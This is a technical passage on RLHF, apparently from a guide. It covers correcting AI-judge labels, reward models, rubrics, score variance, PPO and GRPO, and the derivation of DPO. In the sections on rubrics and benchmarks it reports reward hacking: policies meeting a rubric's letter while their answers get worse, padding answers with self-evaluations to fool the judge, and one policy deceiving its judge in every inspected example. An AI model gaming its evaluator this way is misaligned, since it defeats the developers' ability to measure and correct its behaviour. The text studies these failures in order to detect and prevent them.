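Some control experiments that started from the labels of a weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, help explain the gains. Five cycles without any human labels left accuracy on HH-RLHF near 75%, so the reward model couldn't correct the judge's errors by itself. Five cycles with human labels but without the repetition and the filtering of uncertain pairs reached only 75.8%, compared with 87.7% for the full procedure. Choosing the right pairs for people to label is therefore not enough if thousands of wrong labels outnumber theirs. That may be why Lee and colleagues gained nothing from combining human and AI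 labels, though they tested a different setup.

The accuracy figures for HH-RLHF are suspiciously high, since Lee and colleagues' best prompts matched the original human labels in Anthropic's data only about 70% of the time. An appendix to *RLTHF* explains the difference. The team trained a reward model on the original human labels, reversed every label that conflicted with the model's predictions (25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR), and treated the result as the truth. Whenever the procedure called for a human label, the team used one from this altered set instead of having a person label the pair.

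The table shows how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet, acting as the evaluator, preferred the DPO-trained models to the same fine-tuned model.

| Labels used for DPO | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus "human" labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| The full procedure with 6–7% "human" labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Original human labels for all pairs | 51.0% | 59.4% |
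| Altered "human" labels for all pairs | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The 6% of targeted labels beat a full set of altered labels by 58.1% to 55.7%. The altered labels beat the original human ones, so many of the reversals were probably real corrections. But the experiment simulates annotators whose choices are much more consistent than those in the original data, while real annotators would label the hardest pairs, where they disagree most. The Microsoft team plausibly argues that people with fewer pairs to label will make fewer mistakes, but the experiment doesn't test this. Reversing labels that contradict the majority pattern can also erase a minority's preferences, not just errors.

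The method finds scattered mistakes by looking for labels that break the pattern, but it misses a bias that is part of the pattern. If GPT-4o nearly always prefers the longer answer, the reward model learns to prefer it too, so the wrong labels have large positive gaps and look reliable. People check some apparently reliable pairs at the start, but these make up less than 0.1% of the dataset.

### Measuring and correcting a consistent bias

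To detect a consistent bias, a team can have people label a random sample of pairs that the judge has also labelled. Suppose a team wants to know how often people would prefer model A's answers to model B's. The judge prefers A in 62% of 10,000 pairs. On another 500 random pairs of the same kind, the judge prefers A in 60% and people prefer A in 52%. The judge therefore overrates A by about 8 percentage points, and subtracting them gives a corrected estimate:

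62% − (60% − 52%) = 54%

The correction removes the bias on average, but it adds noise because it relies on only 500 pairs. The amount of noise depends on how often the judge and people disagree on individual pairs, which can't be worked out from the three percentages. If they disagree on 10% of pairs, the corrected estimate has a standard error (its typical sampling error) of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.2 points for the 500 human labels alone, so the judge helps. If they disagree on 30%, the standard error rises to 2.5 points, and the team would have done better to ignore the judge. The break-even point is about 24%, which is less than the 27% disagreement between two of OpenAI's own labellers.

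Weighting the judge's contribution solves this problem. The same estimate can be written as the human result plus the difference between the judge's two results, or 52% + (62% − 60%). Multiplying that difference by a number between 0 and 1 adds no bias, because both results come from the same judge on the same kind of pair and differ only by chance. With 30% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.4, which gives an estimate of 52.8%, and using the judge helps about as much as collecting 18% more human labels. With 10% disagreement, the best weight is about 0.8, and the judge makes the 500 labels as useful as roughly 1,300.

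This calculation needs a random sample. RLTHF sends people the pairs that the judge is most likely to get wrong, so the judge's error rate on those pairs would greatly exaggerate its overall error rate. A team that wants both benefits should also have people label a randomly chosen set of pairs, and keep that set separate from the targeted one.

### Applying the correction during training

A win rate is a single number, but training requires a correction for every step. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build the correction into the quantity that DPO minimises. The judge labels the human-labelled pairs as well, so each of them has two labels. Training then minimises

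(loss with the judge's labels on the large set) − (loss with the judge's labels on the small set − loss with human labels on the small set)

The second bracket estimates how much the judge's errors distort the loss, as the 8 points did for the win rate. If the human-labelled answers came from a different model, a classifier estimates how typical each pair is of the new answers, and more typical pairs get more weight.

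To test the method, Xia and colleagues gave judges a known bias towards the first answer, longer answers or answers the judge itself would be likely to write. These judges agreed with the trusted labels 63% to 67% of the time. The training data mixed the judges' labels with trusted labels, which made up 20% of the total. On the summary task, a model trained on this mix with ordinary DPO wrote summaries that beat the dataset's reference summaries 71.8% of the time. The win rate was 74.6% with the corrected version and 81.6% with DPO on trusted labels alone. Across the three tasks, the correction closed roughly 30% to 55% of the gap between training on mixed labels and training only on trusted ones.

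For summaries and dialogue, the "trusted" labels came from Claude Haiku 5.5 rather than from humans, and the same model scored the results. The correction still helped when a GPT model that had played no part in training did the scoring, raising the win rate on summaries from 71.9% to 74.1%. The experiments therefore show that one model's labels can correct another's, but it is not yet known how well the method handles annotators who contradict one another. The figures come from one trained policy per method, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

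Xia and colleagues' other method, DIPO, drops the Bradley-Terry assumption and directly estimates how often the policy's answers would beat the reference model's. Its results were less consistent. On summaries, it raised the win rate from 65.6% to 69.8% with Haiku as the judge but lowered it slightly with the GPT model. A version that gives the trusted labels extra weight did better with both judges, but it also halves the effective KL penalty, so some of the gain may come from letting the policy move further from the reference model.

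Both methods try to remove the judge's bias completely. With few human labels, that can be a mistake, because the correction itself is so noisy. In *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the size of the correction is adjustable. The method acts on the gradient, which is the direction in which a training step changes the model's parameters. A number *a* sets how much of the correction to apply, from 0 for none to 1 for all of it. When AI labels are plentiful, the best value is

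*a* = *B*² / (*B*² + *S*/*n*)

Here *B* is the size of the judge's bias, *n* is the number of human labels and *S* is the part of the variation in the human signal that the judge's labels can't predict. The formula also applies to the win-rate example. With a true bias of 8 points and 30% disagreement, 500 human labels give *a* = 0.94, so nearly all of the correction is worth applying. With 20 labels, *a* falls to 0.38. In training, nobody knows *B* and *S* in advance, so the program adjusts *a* as it goes.

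Frankel and colleagues tested this on a public set of about 80,000 preference pairs, training only the final scoring layer of a reward model. They kept the original labels for 1% of the training pairs and reversed 20% of the rest at random to imitate a poor judge. The model trained with ABC-Align chose the preferred answer in 77% of test pairs, compared with 70% for an existing method that removes all bias and 64% for training on the 1% alone. In a DPO experiment with 5% original labels and 10% of the others reversed, ABC-Align scored 72% and the existing method 69%. Training on original labels alone scored 68%, even when it used 30% of them.

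Random reversals are the easiest kind of error to overcome because they don't favour any type of answer. Frankel and colleagues therefore also used real reward models as judges, with original labels for 5% of the pairs. ABC-Align again did best, but its scores didn't consistently rise with the judge's accuracy. It scored 76% with a judge that agreed with the original labels 82% of the time, and 78% with a judge that agreed only 74% of the time. With an untrained judge that was no better than chance, it scored 71%, compared with 66% for the original labels alone. That judge had no information about the answers, so some of ABC-Align's advantage must come from another effect of the method, such as steadier training, or from chance.

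### The factor-of-two limit

However many AI labels a team collects, they can replace only so many human ones if the result has to be unbiased. In the win-rate example, the best weighting makes each human label worth up to

1 / (1 − ρ²)

ordinary labels, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. A correlation of 0.5 gives a factor of 1.33, and it takes a correlation of 0.71 to reach 2.

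Suppose a judge marks a strong model's answers as right or wrong to help estimate how often the model is right. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge's marks are no more accurate than the model's answers, no method of correcting the estimate for the judge's bias can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half.

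The reason is clearest with a good model. If a model gets 90% of questions right and the judge marks 90% of its answers correctly, then 1,000 answers include 100 wrong ones, and the judge also marks 100 answers incorrectly. If all the judge's errors are right answers marked wrong, the factor is 1.8. If they are split evenly between right and wrong answers, it's only 1.25.

The theorem concerns unbiased estimates of a model's performance, so it doesn't imply that training needs at least half as many human labels. Training can succeed with biased labels as long as they push the policy in a useful direction, and the RLAIF policies improved without any human preference labels. But methods that require an unbiased gradient face a similar limit. Frankel and colleagues prove that the gradient's noise can't fall below *S*/*n*, which is the noise from human labels alone multiplied by (1 − ρ²). More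 human labels or a judge that agrees better with people would lower that limit, but more AI labels wouldn't. ABC-Align gets below it only by allowing some of the judge's bias.

The factor of two doesn't apply when a company trains a small model and uses a much stronger one as the judge. A developer of the strongest models may have no better judge than the model it is training. That developer can still train on AI labels, but to measure without bias whether people prefer the result, it will need at least half as many human labels as it would without a judge.

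## Building the scorer: reward models, reasoning judges and rubrics

During reinforcement learning, each new answer from the policy needs a score. Developers can get it from a reward model that outputs a single number, a language model that reasons in words before giving a score, or a language model that checks the answer against a rubric (a written list of criteria).

### Training a scalar reward model

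A language model normally ends with a layer that scores every possible next token. To make a scalar reward model, developers replace that layer with one that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and answer into a single number. They then train the network on preference pairs.

The model scores the two answers in a pair separately. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the chosen answer wins, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that probability:

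loss = log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score))

If the chosen answer scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the predicted probability is 73% and the loss is log(1 + exp(−1)) = 0.31. If the scores are swapped, the loss is log(1 + exp(1)) = 1.31. The gradient that pushes the two scores apart equals the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin therefore barely change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

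In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained 120 reward models to find out which training choices matter. The starting model made a large difference. The best reward model built on the plain pretrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 64.9 on their benchmark, while the best one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8. Combining two preference datasets worked better than using either alone. Eight of the 18 best models were trained on the data twice, although developers usually go through it only once to avoid overfitting.

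To validate a reward model, developers keep some pairs out of training and count how often the model scores the chosen answer higher. Errors in the labels limit this figure. If each label is right 84% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for OpenAI's annotators, a reward model that always finds the better answer will match only 84% of the held-out labels. Developers should also check calibration. Answers that the model gives a 73% chance of being chosen should be chosen about 73% of the time.

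### Reward models that reason in words

A generative reward model writes an assessment before giving its verdict, so unlike a scalar reward model, it can write out a calculation first. An AI judge that explains its choice is a simple version, and developers can also train a model specifically to judge.

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, DeepSeek-GRM, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It reads a prompt with one or more answers, writes down principles that matter for that prompt, criticises each answer and gives each a score from 1 to 10. In the first stage of training, the model makes several attempts at each example in a preference dataset and learns to imitate those whose scores agree with the label. The developers leave out examples that it always gets right. The second stage is reinforcement learning, with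 a reward of +1 when the best answer gets the highest score and −1 when it doesn't. Both stages need only ordinary preference labels, so nobody has to write critiques by hand.

The written assessment varies from one attempt to the next, so developers can sample several and add up the scores. DeepSeek-GRM's average score across a set of benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one judgement to 70.6 with eight and 71.0 with 32. Using another reward model to discard poor critiques raised the 32-judgement score to 72.8. Repeated sampling doesn't help a scalar model because it returns the same number every time.

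Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a scalar model from the same base model with compatible data. It averaged 68.6, against 69.9 for a single deterministic judgement from DeepSeek-GRM, but the gaps were much larger on some tasks. The scalar model scored higher on tasks with checkable answers (66.7 to 59.8), while DeepSeek-GRM scored higher on RMB, a benchmark of everyday requests (69.0 to 57.9).

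Generative reward models can judge checkable tasks well. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that first decides what kind of request it is judging. For mathematics or code, it solves the problem itself and compares both answers with its solution. For conversation, it writes a weighted rubric and uses it to judge the answers. A version with 32 billion parameters reached 91.8% on the mathematics part of RM-Bench, where the previous best model scored 73%. Scalar models were still ahead on the older RewardBench, where the best scored 95.1, compared with 91.4 for the best RM-R1 model.

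RM-R1 picks the best answer, but reinforcement learning needs a number for each answer. One solution is to use the probability the model assigns to its verdict. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, found that this works poorly when the model writes out its reasoning first, because it is then nearly always certain. In a version that rated one answer at a time, 88% of the probabilities were below 0.1 or above 0.9, which leaves little room to distinguish a good answer from an excellent one. The researchers instead compared each new answer with eight fixed reference answers and counted its wins.

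Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested these options with reward models trained on the same preference labels from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. The table shows how often an AI judge preferred the resulting policy's answers to GPT-4's on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark.

| Source of the score | Win rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Scalar reward model | 33.2% | 8.2 hours |
| Generative model, probability of its verdict | 35.8% | 10.5 hours |
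| Generative model, wins against reference answers | 39.4% | 10.6 hours |
| The same, with eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 11.8 hours |

The generative models had an extra advantage because they also learned from the annotators' written explanations. The comparison therefore supports using a generative model when such explanations exist, but is less informative for projects that have only the annotators' choices.

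### Scoring against a rubric

A generative reward model makes up its criteria as it goes. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, fix them in advance, with a separate rubric for each prompt. A strong language model reads the prompt and a trusted reference answer, then lists 7 to 20 criteria that a judge can check one at a time. Each criterion has a weight: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important, 0.3 if optional and 0.9 if it concerns a mistake to avoid. The score is

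total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

A rubric for treating a minor burn might have one criterion of each kind. The answer must say to cool the burn under running water (essential), should say when to see a doctor (important), may mention pain relief (optional) and must not recommend butter (a mistake to avoid). The weights add up to 2.9. An answer that leaves out only the pain relief scores 2.6 / 2.9 = 0.90, and one that leaves out only the water scores 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66.

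In a variant, the judge sees the whole rubric and gives the answer one rating from 1 to 10. This did slightly better than fixed weights, but a single rating doesn't show which criteria the answer met. The next table compares policies trained with this variant to policies trained with ratings that used no rubric. Both were tested on a held-out part of HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

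| Basis of the judge's rating | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| The answer and a reference answer | 31.7% |
| An AI-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| An AI-written rubric, made with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answer, with or without a rubric. HealthBench also suits rubric training unusually well, because it grades answers against physicians' rubrics and GPT-4o mini was the judge in both training and evaluation. GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test without rubrics, provides better evidence. Rubric training improved accuracy on it by up to a relative 7% over training on plain ratings. One generic rubric for every prompt worked less well, because it missed what each question required.

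Gunjal and colleagues had the judge score each answer alone, whereas the later *MatrixReward* (2026) compares answers with one another on each criterion. *MatrixReward* averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks, while a standard method that scores answers one at a time averaged 56.1. The win-counting method of Wang, Zhu and colleagues, in the version that compares new answers with one another, reached 61.8 in the same test. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from comparing answers, rather than from *MatrixReward*'s particular way of comparing them.

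The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a proof that any finite, fixed list of criteria fails to capture some possible true reward. The proof doesn't show how much a sensible rubric misses, but policies tend to exploit the gaps during training. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), policies learn to satisfy the letter of a rubric while their answers get worse overall. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites models that added long evaluations of their own work to fool the judge.

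*RubricArmor* repairs faulty criteria before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some criteria at each step, so the policy is less likely to fit itself to one exact list.

### Cost, transparency and correction

Reward models, reasoning judges and rubrics differ most in how much work each score takes and in what a developer can do when a score is wrong.

| | Scalar reward model | Generative reward model | Rubric |
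|---|---|---|---|
| Work per score | Reading the answer once | Reading it and writing up to about 1,000 tokens | One verdict per criterion, or one for the whole list |
| Work beforehand | Training on preference pairs | Training, or only a prompt | Writing a rubric for each prompt |
| Visible reasons | None | A written assessment | The criteria that the answer met |
| Correcting a mistake | New pairs and retraining | New instructions or retraining | Editing a criterion or its weight |

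In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges to imitate a much larger model, gpt-oss-120b, which served as the standard of quality. An 8-billion-parameter judge agreed more closely with that standard when it reasoned for longer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.80 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning, 0.86 with 200 tokens and 0.89 with 982. Running the reasoning judges took as many servers as training the policy.

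The computation grows quickly with the number of answers per prompt. For eight answers, a scalar reward model reads eight texts. A judge that writes 982 tokens per answer produces nearly 7,900 tokens, and a judge that checks ten criteria separately gives 80 short verdicts. Comparing every pair of answers takes 28 judgements, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found that training with such comparisons took about six times as long as training with single scores.

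Two papers describe ways to reduce the computation a judge needs. In *Reason Only When Needed* (2026), the judge makes five quick judgements and reasons at length only if they disagree too much. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a simple classifier that reads a frozen language model's internal state and estimates the probability that an answer meets each criterion, so the judge doesn't have to write anything.

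*Open Rubric System* (2026) points out that a single number can hide which criterion decided a judgement, which makes errors hard to trace. A written assessment helps only if its reasoning is sound. *R-Align* (2026) tested generative reward models by training policies with them. The reward models' accuracy on held-out HelpSteer3 labels had a correlation of only 0.37 with the policies' later performance. The correlation was 0.95 when a verdict counted as correct only if its reasoning was also sound. Label accuracy had little chance to predict performance because it ranged only from 73% to 76% across the reward models, but the 0.95 correlation is still a good reason to read the assessments.

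### What a benchmark score predicts

A developer choosing an existing reward model will probably start from a public benchmark. RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, and for most of them the scorer must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Five parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and keeping to the question. A sixth checks that equally correct answers, such as "red" and "green" for a colour of the rainbow, get similar scores. The best model in the published results, Skywork-Reward-V2, scored 84.1% overall but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

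Malik and colleagues then tested whether these benchmark scores predict how well a scorer works in practice. For best-of-n, one language model generated 16 answers to each test prompt, and each of 113 scorers selected the answer it rated highest. The correlation between a scorer's benchmark score and the quality of its selected answers was 0.87.

In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a better benchmark score made little difference beyond a modest standard. The team trained the same starting policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with 17 reward models, using a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy began with an average score of 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 raised it to about the same level, close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved.

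Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped. They were trained from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the policy came from Tulu. Both models start from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training, so a reward model can be a poor match even for a policy that shares its pretrained model. Results also fell when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model, which may contribute to the problem, though the experiments don't establish the cause. They recommend applying a good reward model's training recipe to one's own starting model.

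An earlier paper, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), found that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

Agreement with a trusted judge can be misleading in the same way. Liu, Yu and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter judge to score without reasoning. Its agreement with gpt-oss-120b, the trusted judge, was 0.88, slightly higher than the 0.86 of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. Yet policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up with top scores from those judges while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. Adding rubrics raised the larger judge's agreement to 0.90 but didn't prevent this.

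Policies trained with the reasoning judges kept improving when graded by gpt-oss-120b. But one policy had learned to write text that deceived the judge without answering the request, and it did this in all 100 examples the team inspected. It also deceived GPT-4.1 on a public benchmark, winning about 90% of the creative-writing comparisons.

### Why the spread of scores matters

The gap between benchmarks and training exists partly because accuracy depends only on how a scorer ranks answers, while the size of a training step also depends on how far apart the scores are.

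Suppose the policy gives four answers to a prompt, each 25% of the time, and two scorers rank them identically.

| Answer | Scorer 1 | Scorer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.47 |

Both scorers give an average score of 0.50. In a simple version of reinforcement learning, a step multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score − average) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%. With scorer 1, A's probability rises from 25% to 36% and D's falls to 16%. With scorer 2, A's rises to just under 26% and D's falls to 24%, so the policy hardly learns from this scorer even though its accuracy is perfect.

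In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove a general version. They measure spread as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own answers to a prompt. The minimum training time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so if the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, that minimum becomes ten times as long.

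In the main experiment, an existing reward model, ArmoRM, stood in for true quality, and other reward models were trained on its preferences. These differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself. Another scorer ranked every answer exactly as ArmoRM did but gave scores that were closer together. All the scorers used the same overall scale.

| Scorer | Variance of scores | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
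|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate scorer raised true quality more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first passes through the data, training on one imperfect reward model beat training on ArmoRM's own scores. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated with variance at 0.83, with accuracy at −0.40 and with a combination of the two at 0.94. The negative correlation is due in large part to the deliberately compressed scorer, and Razin and colleagues don't claim that accuracy is harmful in general. With longer training, the imperfect scorers stopped helping sooner. In another experiment, training on the public reward model with the widest spread of scores raised that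 model's scores the most but did not bring the best true quality, because the model was inaccurate.

The spread of a scorer's scores also depends on the policy. A scorer may clearly separate one model's typical answers but give another's nearly equal scores, which is a possible reason for the family effect in RewardBench 2. Spread doesn't affect best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores.

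Some algorithms compensate for a narrow spread. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. In the example, answer A gets nearly the same result from scorer 1 (+1.37) and scorer 2 (+1.34). But when the spread is narrow, the division also magnifies errors. A random error of 0.02 is small next to scorer 1's gaps of 0.2 or more, but it is as large as the gap between neighbouring answers for scorer 2. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO.

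### Style, length and unfamiliar answers

Reward models can learn to reward an answer's appearance, as NVIDIA's did when padding helped incorrect answers win. RM-Bench tests for this by presenting the same content in different styles, and in its hard setting the worse answer has the more elaborate style. An 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model picked the better answer 46.6% of the time, worse than chance. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning model RM-R1 scored 76.7%, according to Chen and colleagues. The models differ in size and training, so reasoning may not explain the whole gap.

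The simplest way to correct a reward model's bias toward length is to penalize longer answers. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) uses a penalty of 0.001 points per character as a baseline. An extra 1,000 characters then lowers the score by a full point, enough to turn a predicted 73% preference into an even split, whether or not the extra text was useful. A more careful method estimates how scores usually change with length and subtracts that trend. If longer answers in the data tend to be better, this can still remove part of the score that reflects real quality.

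Developers can also change how the reward model is trained. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes ODIN, a method that trains separate outputs for quality and length, then discards the length output before the policy is trained. But *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can shift the pressure of training towards others, so a team that corrects for length bias should retest for biases towards formatting and confident tone.

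A separate problem is that reward models are less accurate on unfamiliar answers. In the experiment with ArmoRM, the reward model trained without any of the policy's answers was 76.2% accurate on other models' text but only 58.7% accurate on the policy's. Training entirely on the policy's answers raised accuracy on those answers to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on other models' text by 13 points. That trade-off is usually worthwhile for reinforcement learning, where the scorer is used on the policy's answers.

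Another repair is an ensemble, which combines several reward models trained separately. Suppose three models on the same scale give an ordinary answer 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9, and a strange one 3.0, 0.3 and 0.2. The averages are 1.0 and 1.17, so the strange answer wins because of one model's mistake. Taking the lowest score instead gives 0.9 and 0.2, so the ordinary answer wins. Neither rule helps if all three models make the same mistake, and they often do when they share training data. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that ensembles are generally more robust than single models but can't fully prevent errors from being exploited. Repeated votes from one generative model also don't help when they share the same mistake.

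### Testing a scorer before training

A useful test of a scorer is to have people label a few hundred pairs of answers, generated from the project's own prompts by the policy about to be trained, and count how often the scorer agrees with them. With 400 pairs, an accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, so a two-point lead over another scorer could easily be chance. Some of the pairs should compare a short correct answer with a long, well-formatted wrong one.

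The team can use the same answers to measure how much the scores vary. It scores perhaps eight answers to each of 100 prompts and compares the typical variation within a prompt with the variation across the whole set. Raw variances from different scorers aren't comparable, because each scorer has its own scale. If most groups of eight get nearly identical scores, this policy will learn slowly from the scorer, or learn mostly noise.

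Best-of-n sampling is then an easy way to test the scorer, because it requires no further training. The scorer picks the best of 16 answers, and people compare its pick with a random one from the same 16. If they don't clearly prefer the scorer's picks, the scorer isn't ready for reinforcement learning.

A scorer that passes earlier tests can still fail once the policy adapts to it, so the last test is a short training run. In *Rubric Dropout*, a second, stronger judge from another model family grades the policy's answers every 20 steps. The warning sign is a widening gap between the two judges' scores, since a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter. The share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger one rejects shows where the policy gets undeserved credit. People should also read a sample of the top-scoring answers, because answers that fool one strong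 judge may fool another too.

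## Training through a reward model or directly on preference pairs

Reinforcement learning with a reward model and DPO both aim to maximize expected reward minus a KL penalty. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error and usually keeps three or four models in memory. DPO needs at most two and trains on a fixed dataset, much like ordinary fine-tuning. Researchers still disagree about how much reinforcement learning gains from the extra computation.

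### One step of reinforcement learning

Each step starts with a batch of prompts. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the program subtracts the KL penalty. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi give, the reward for one answer becomes

adjusted reward = score − β × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference model)

Suppose an answer scores 2.0, its log-probability is −40 under the policy and −45 under the reference model, and β is 0.1. The log-ratio is 5 nats, so the penalty is 0.5 and the adjusted reward is 1.5. An answer that is less likely under the policy than under the reference model gets a small bonus. The penalty averaged over many answers equals β times the KL divergence, which is never negative.

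The program then updates the policy's parameters to raise or lower the probability of each answer's tokens in proportion to the answer's advantage, which is its adjusted reward minus the reward expected for that prompt. An adjusted reward of 1.5 raises the probabilities if the policy usually gets 1.2 on the prompt and lowers them if it usually gets 1.9. Without this comparison, the update would push up the probability of every answer with a positive reward, including poor ones, and the useful differences between answers would be hard to separate from noise.

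### How PPO and GRPO estimate the expected reward

PPO also trains a value model, which Lambert describes as an extra copy of the language model that predicts, at every token, the reward still to come after KL penalties. Suppose it predicts 1.2 when an answer begins, and the prediction drops to 0.6 just after the policy writes a false date. Advantages are usually calculated from such changes, so training corrects the false date more than the sentences before it.

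GRPO, which DeepSeek introduced for training on mathematics, needs no value model because it uses the average reward of each group of answers as the expected reward. This saves memory and avoids training a value model, for which Lambert says there are no established best practices. But GRPO needs more answers per prompt, and in its usual form it gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If an answer with a false date is still the best in its group, the update makes the false date more likely too.

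GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all the answers got the same result. Suppose a scorer gives each of eight answers a 1 or a 0. If four succeed, each success has an advantage of 1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is 2.6. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so these advantages become 0.5 and 0.875. Lambert notes that leaving it out also has a drawback, because the policy may have the most to learn from a prompt with one rare success.

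Both algorithms use clipping to limit how far a single batch can move the policy, since programs often take several gradient steps on the same answers. They compare each token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated the answer. With a limit of 20%, a token that started at 0.30 and has a positive advantage is not pushed up any further once its probability passes 0.36. If its advantage is negative, it is not pushed down any further once its probability falls below 0.24. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves over the whole run.

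Clipping can slow the learning of rare tokens. If a token starts with a probability of 1%, training stops raising that probability once it reaches 1.2%, even if the token begins an important step in the reasoning. Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), a later variant of GRPO, applies one limit to the whole answer, based on the average change per token.

### Deriving DPO

DPO starts from a known fact about the objective, which is that the best policy has an exact formula:

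best policy's probability = reference probability × exp(reward / β) / Z

Z is the sum of (reference probability × exp(reward / β)) over every possible answer to the prompt, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In the earlier example with two answers, the scores were 2.0 and 1.0, the reference model gave each answer a probability of 0.5, and β was 1. The products are 0.5 × exp(2.0) = 3.69 and 0.5 × exp(1.0) = 1.36, so Z is 5.05. Dividing each product by Z gives probabilities of 73% and 27%, the same best policy as before.

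To see why no other policy does better, one can rewrite the objective for any policy as

β × log Z − β × KL(policy, best policy)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when the policy matches the formula. In the example, β × log Z = log 5.05 = 1.62, which is the best policy's total.

Real prompts have far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate Z. Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

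reward = β × log(best policy's probability / reference probability) + β × log Z

For the better answer in the example, this gives log(0.73 / 0.5) + 1.62 = 0.38 + 1.62 = 2.0. For the other, it gives −0.62 + 1.62 = 1.0. These are the original scores, recovered from the policy's and reference model's probabilities and the constant 1.62.

The term with Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between their scores. Subtracting one score from the other therefore cancels it, leaving 0.38 − (−0.62) = 1.0. What remains contains only probabilities that a language model can calculate. DPO puts the policy in training in place of the best policy and applies the usual reward-model loss:

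loss = log(1 + exp(−β × (chosen shift − rejected shift)))

In DPO, an answer's implicit reward is β times its log-probability under the policy minus its log-probability under the reference model, with β multiplying the whole difference. DPO therefore fits a reward model, as Lambert stresses, but the policy itself serves as that model.

The gradient pushes the chosen answer's log-probability up and the rejected answer's down. The weight on both is β times the probability, according to the implicit rewards, that the rejected answer is preferred, much as in training an ordinary reward model.

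The β in this loss restrains the policy less firmly than the penalty in reinforcement learning. Raheja and Pochhi point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the exact solution, not during the training that leads to it. If a dataset contains one label per pair, the loss also falls whenever the gap between the two shifts grows, however large the gap already is. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) instead uses a squared loss that is lowest when the gap reaches a target. In Raheja and Pochhi's version, the target for β × gap is 1, so with β at 0.1 the loss rises once the gap exceeds 10 nats.

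### How the chosen answer can become less likely

Only the gap between the two shifts enters the DPO loss. The table shows three cases with β at 0.1.

| | Chosen shift | Rejected shift | β × gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Chosen rises, rejected falls | +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Both fall | −1 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.47 |

In the second row, the chosen answer becomes about seven times as likely as before. In the third row, it becomes about a third as likely, yet the loss is the same. According to Lambert, DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one's more.

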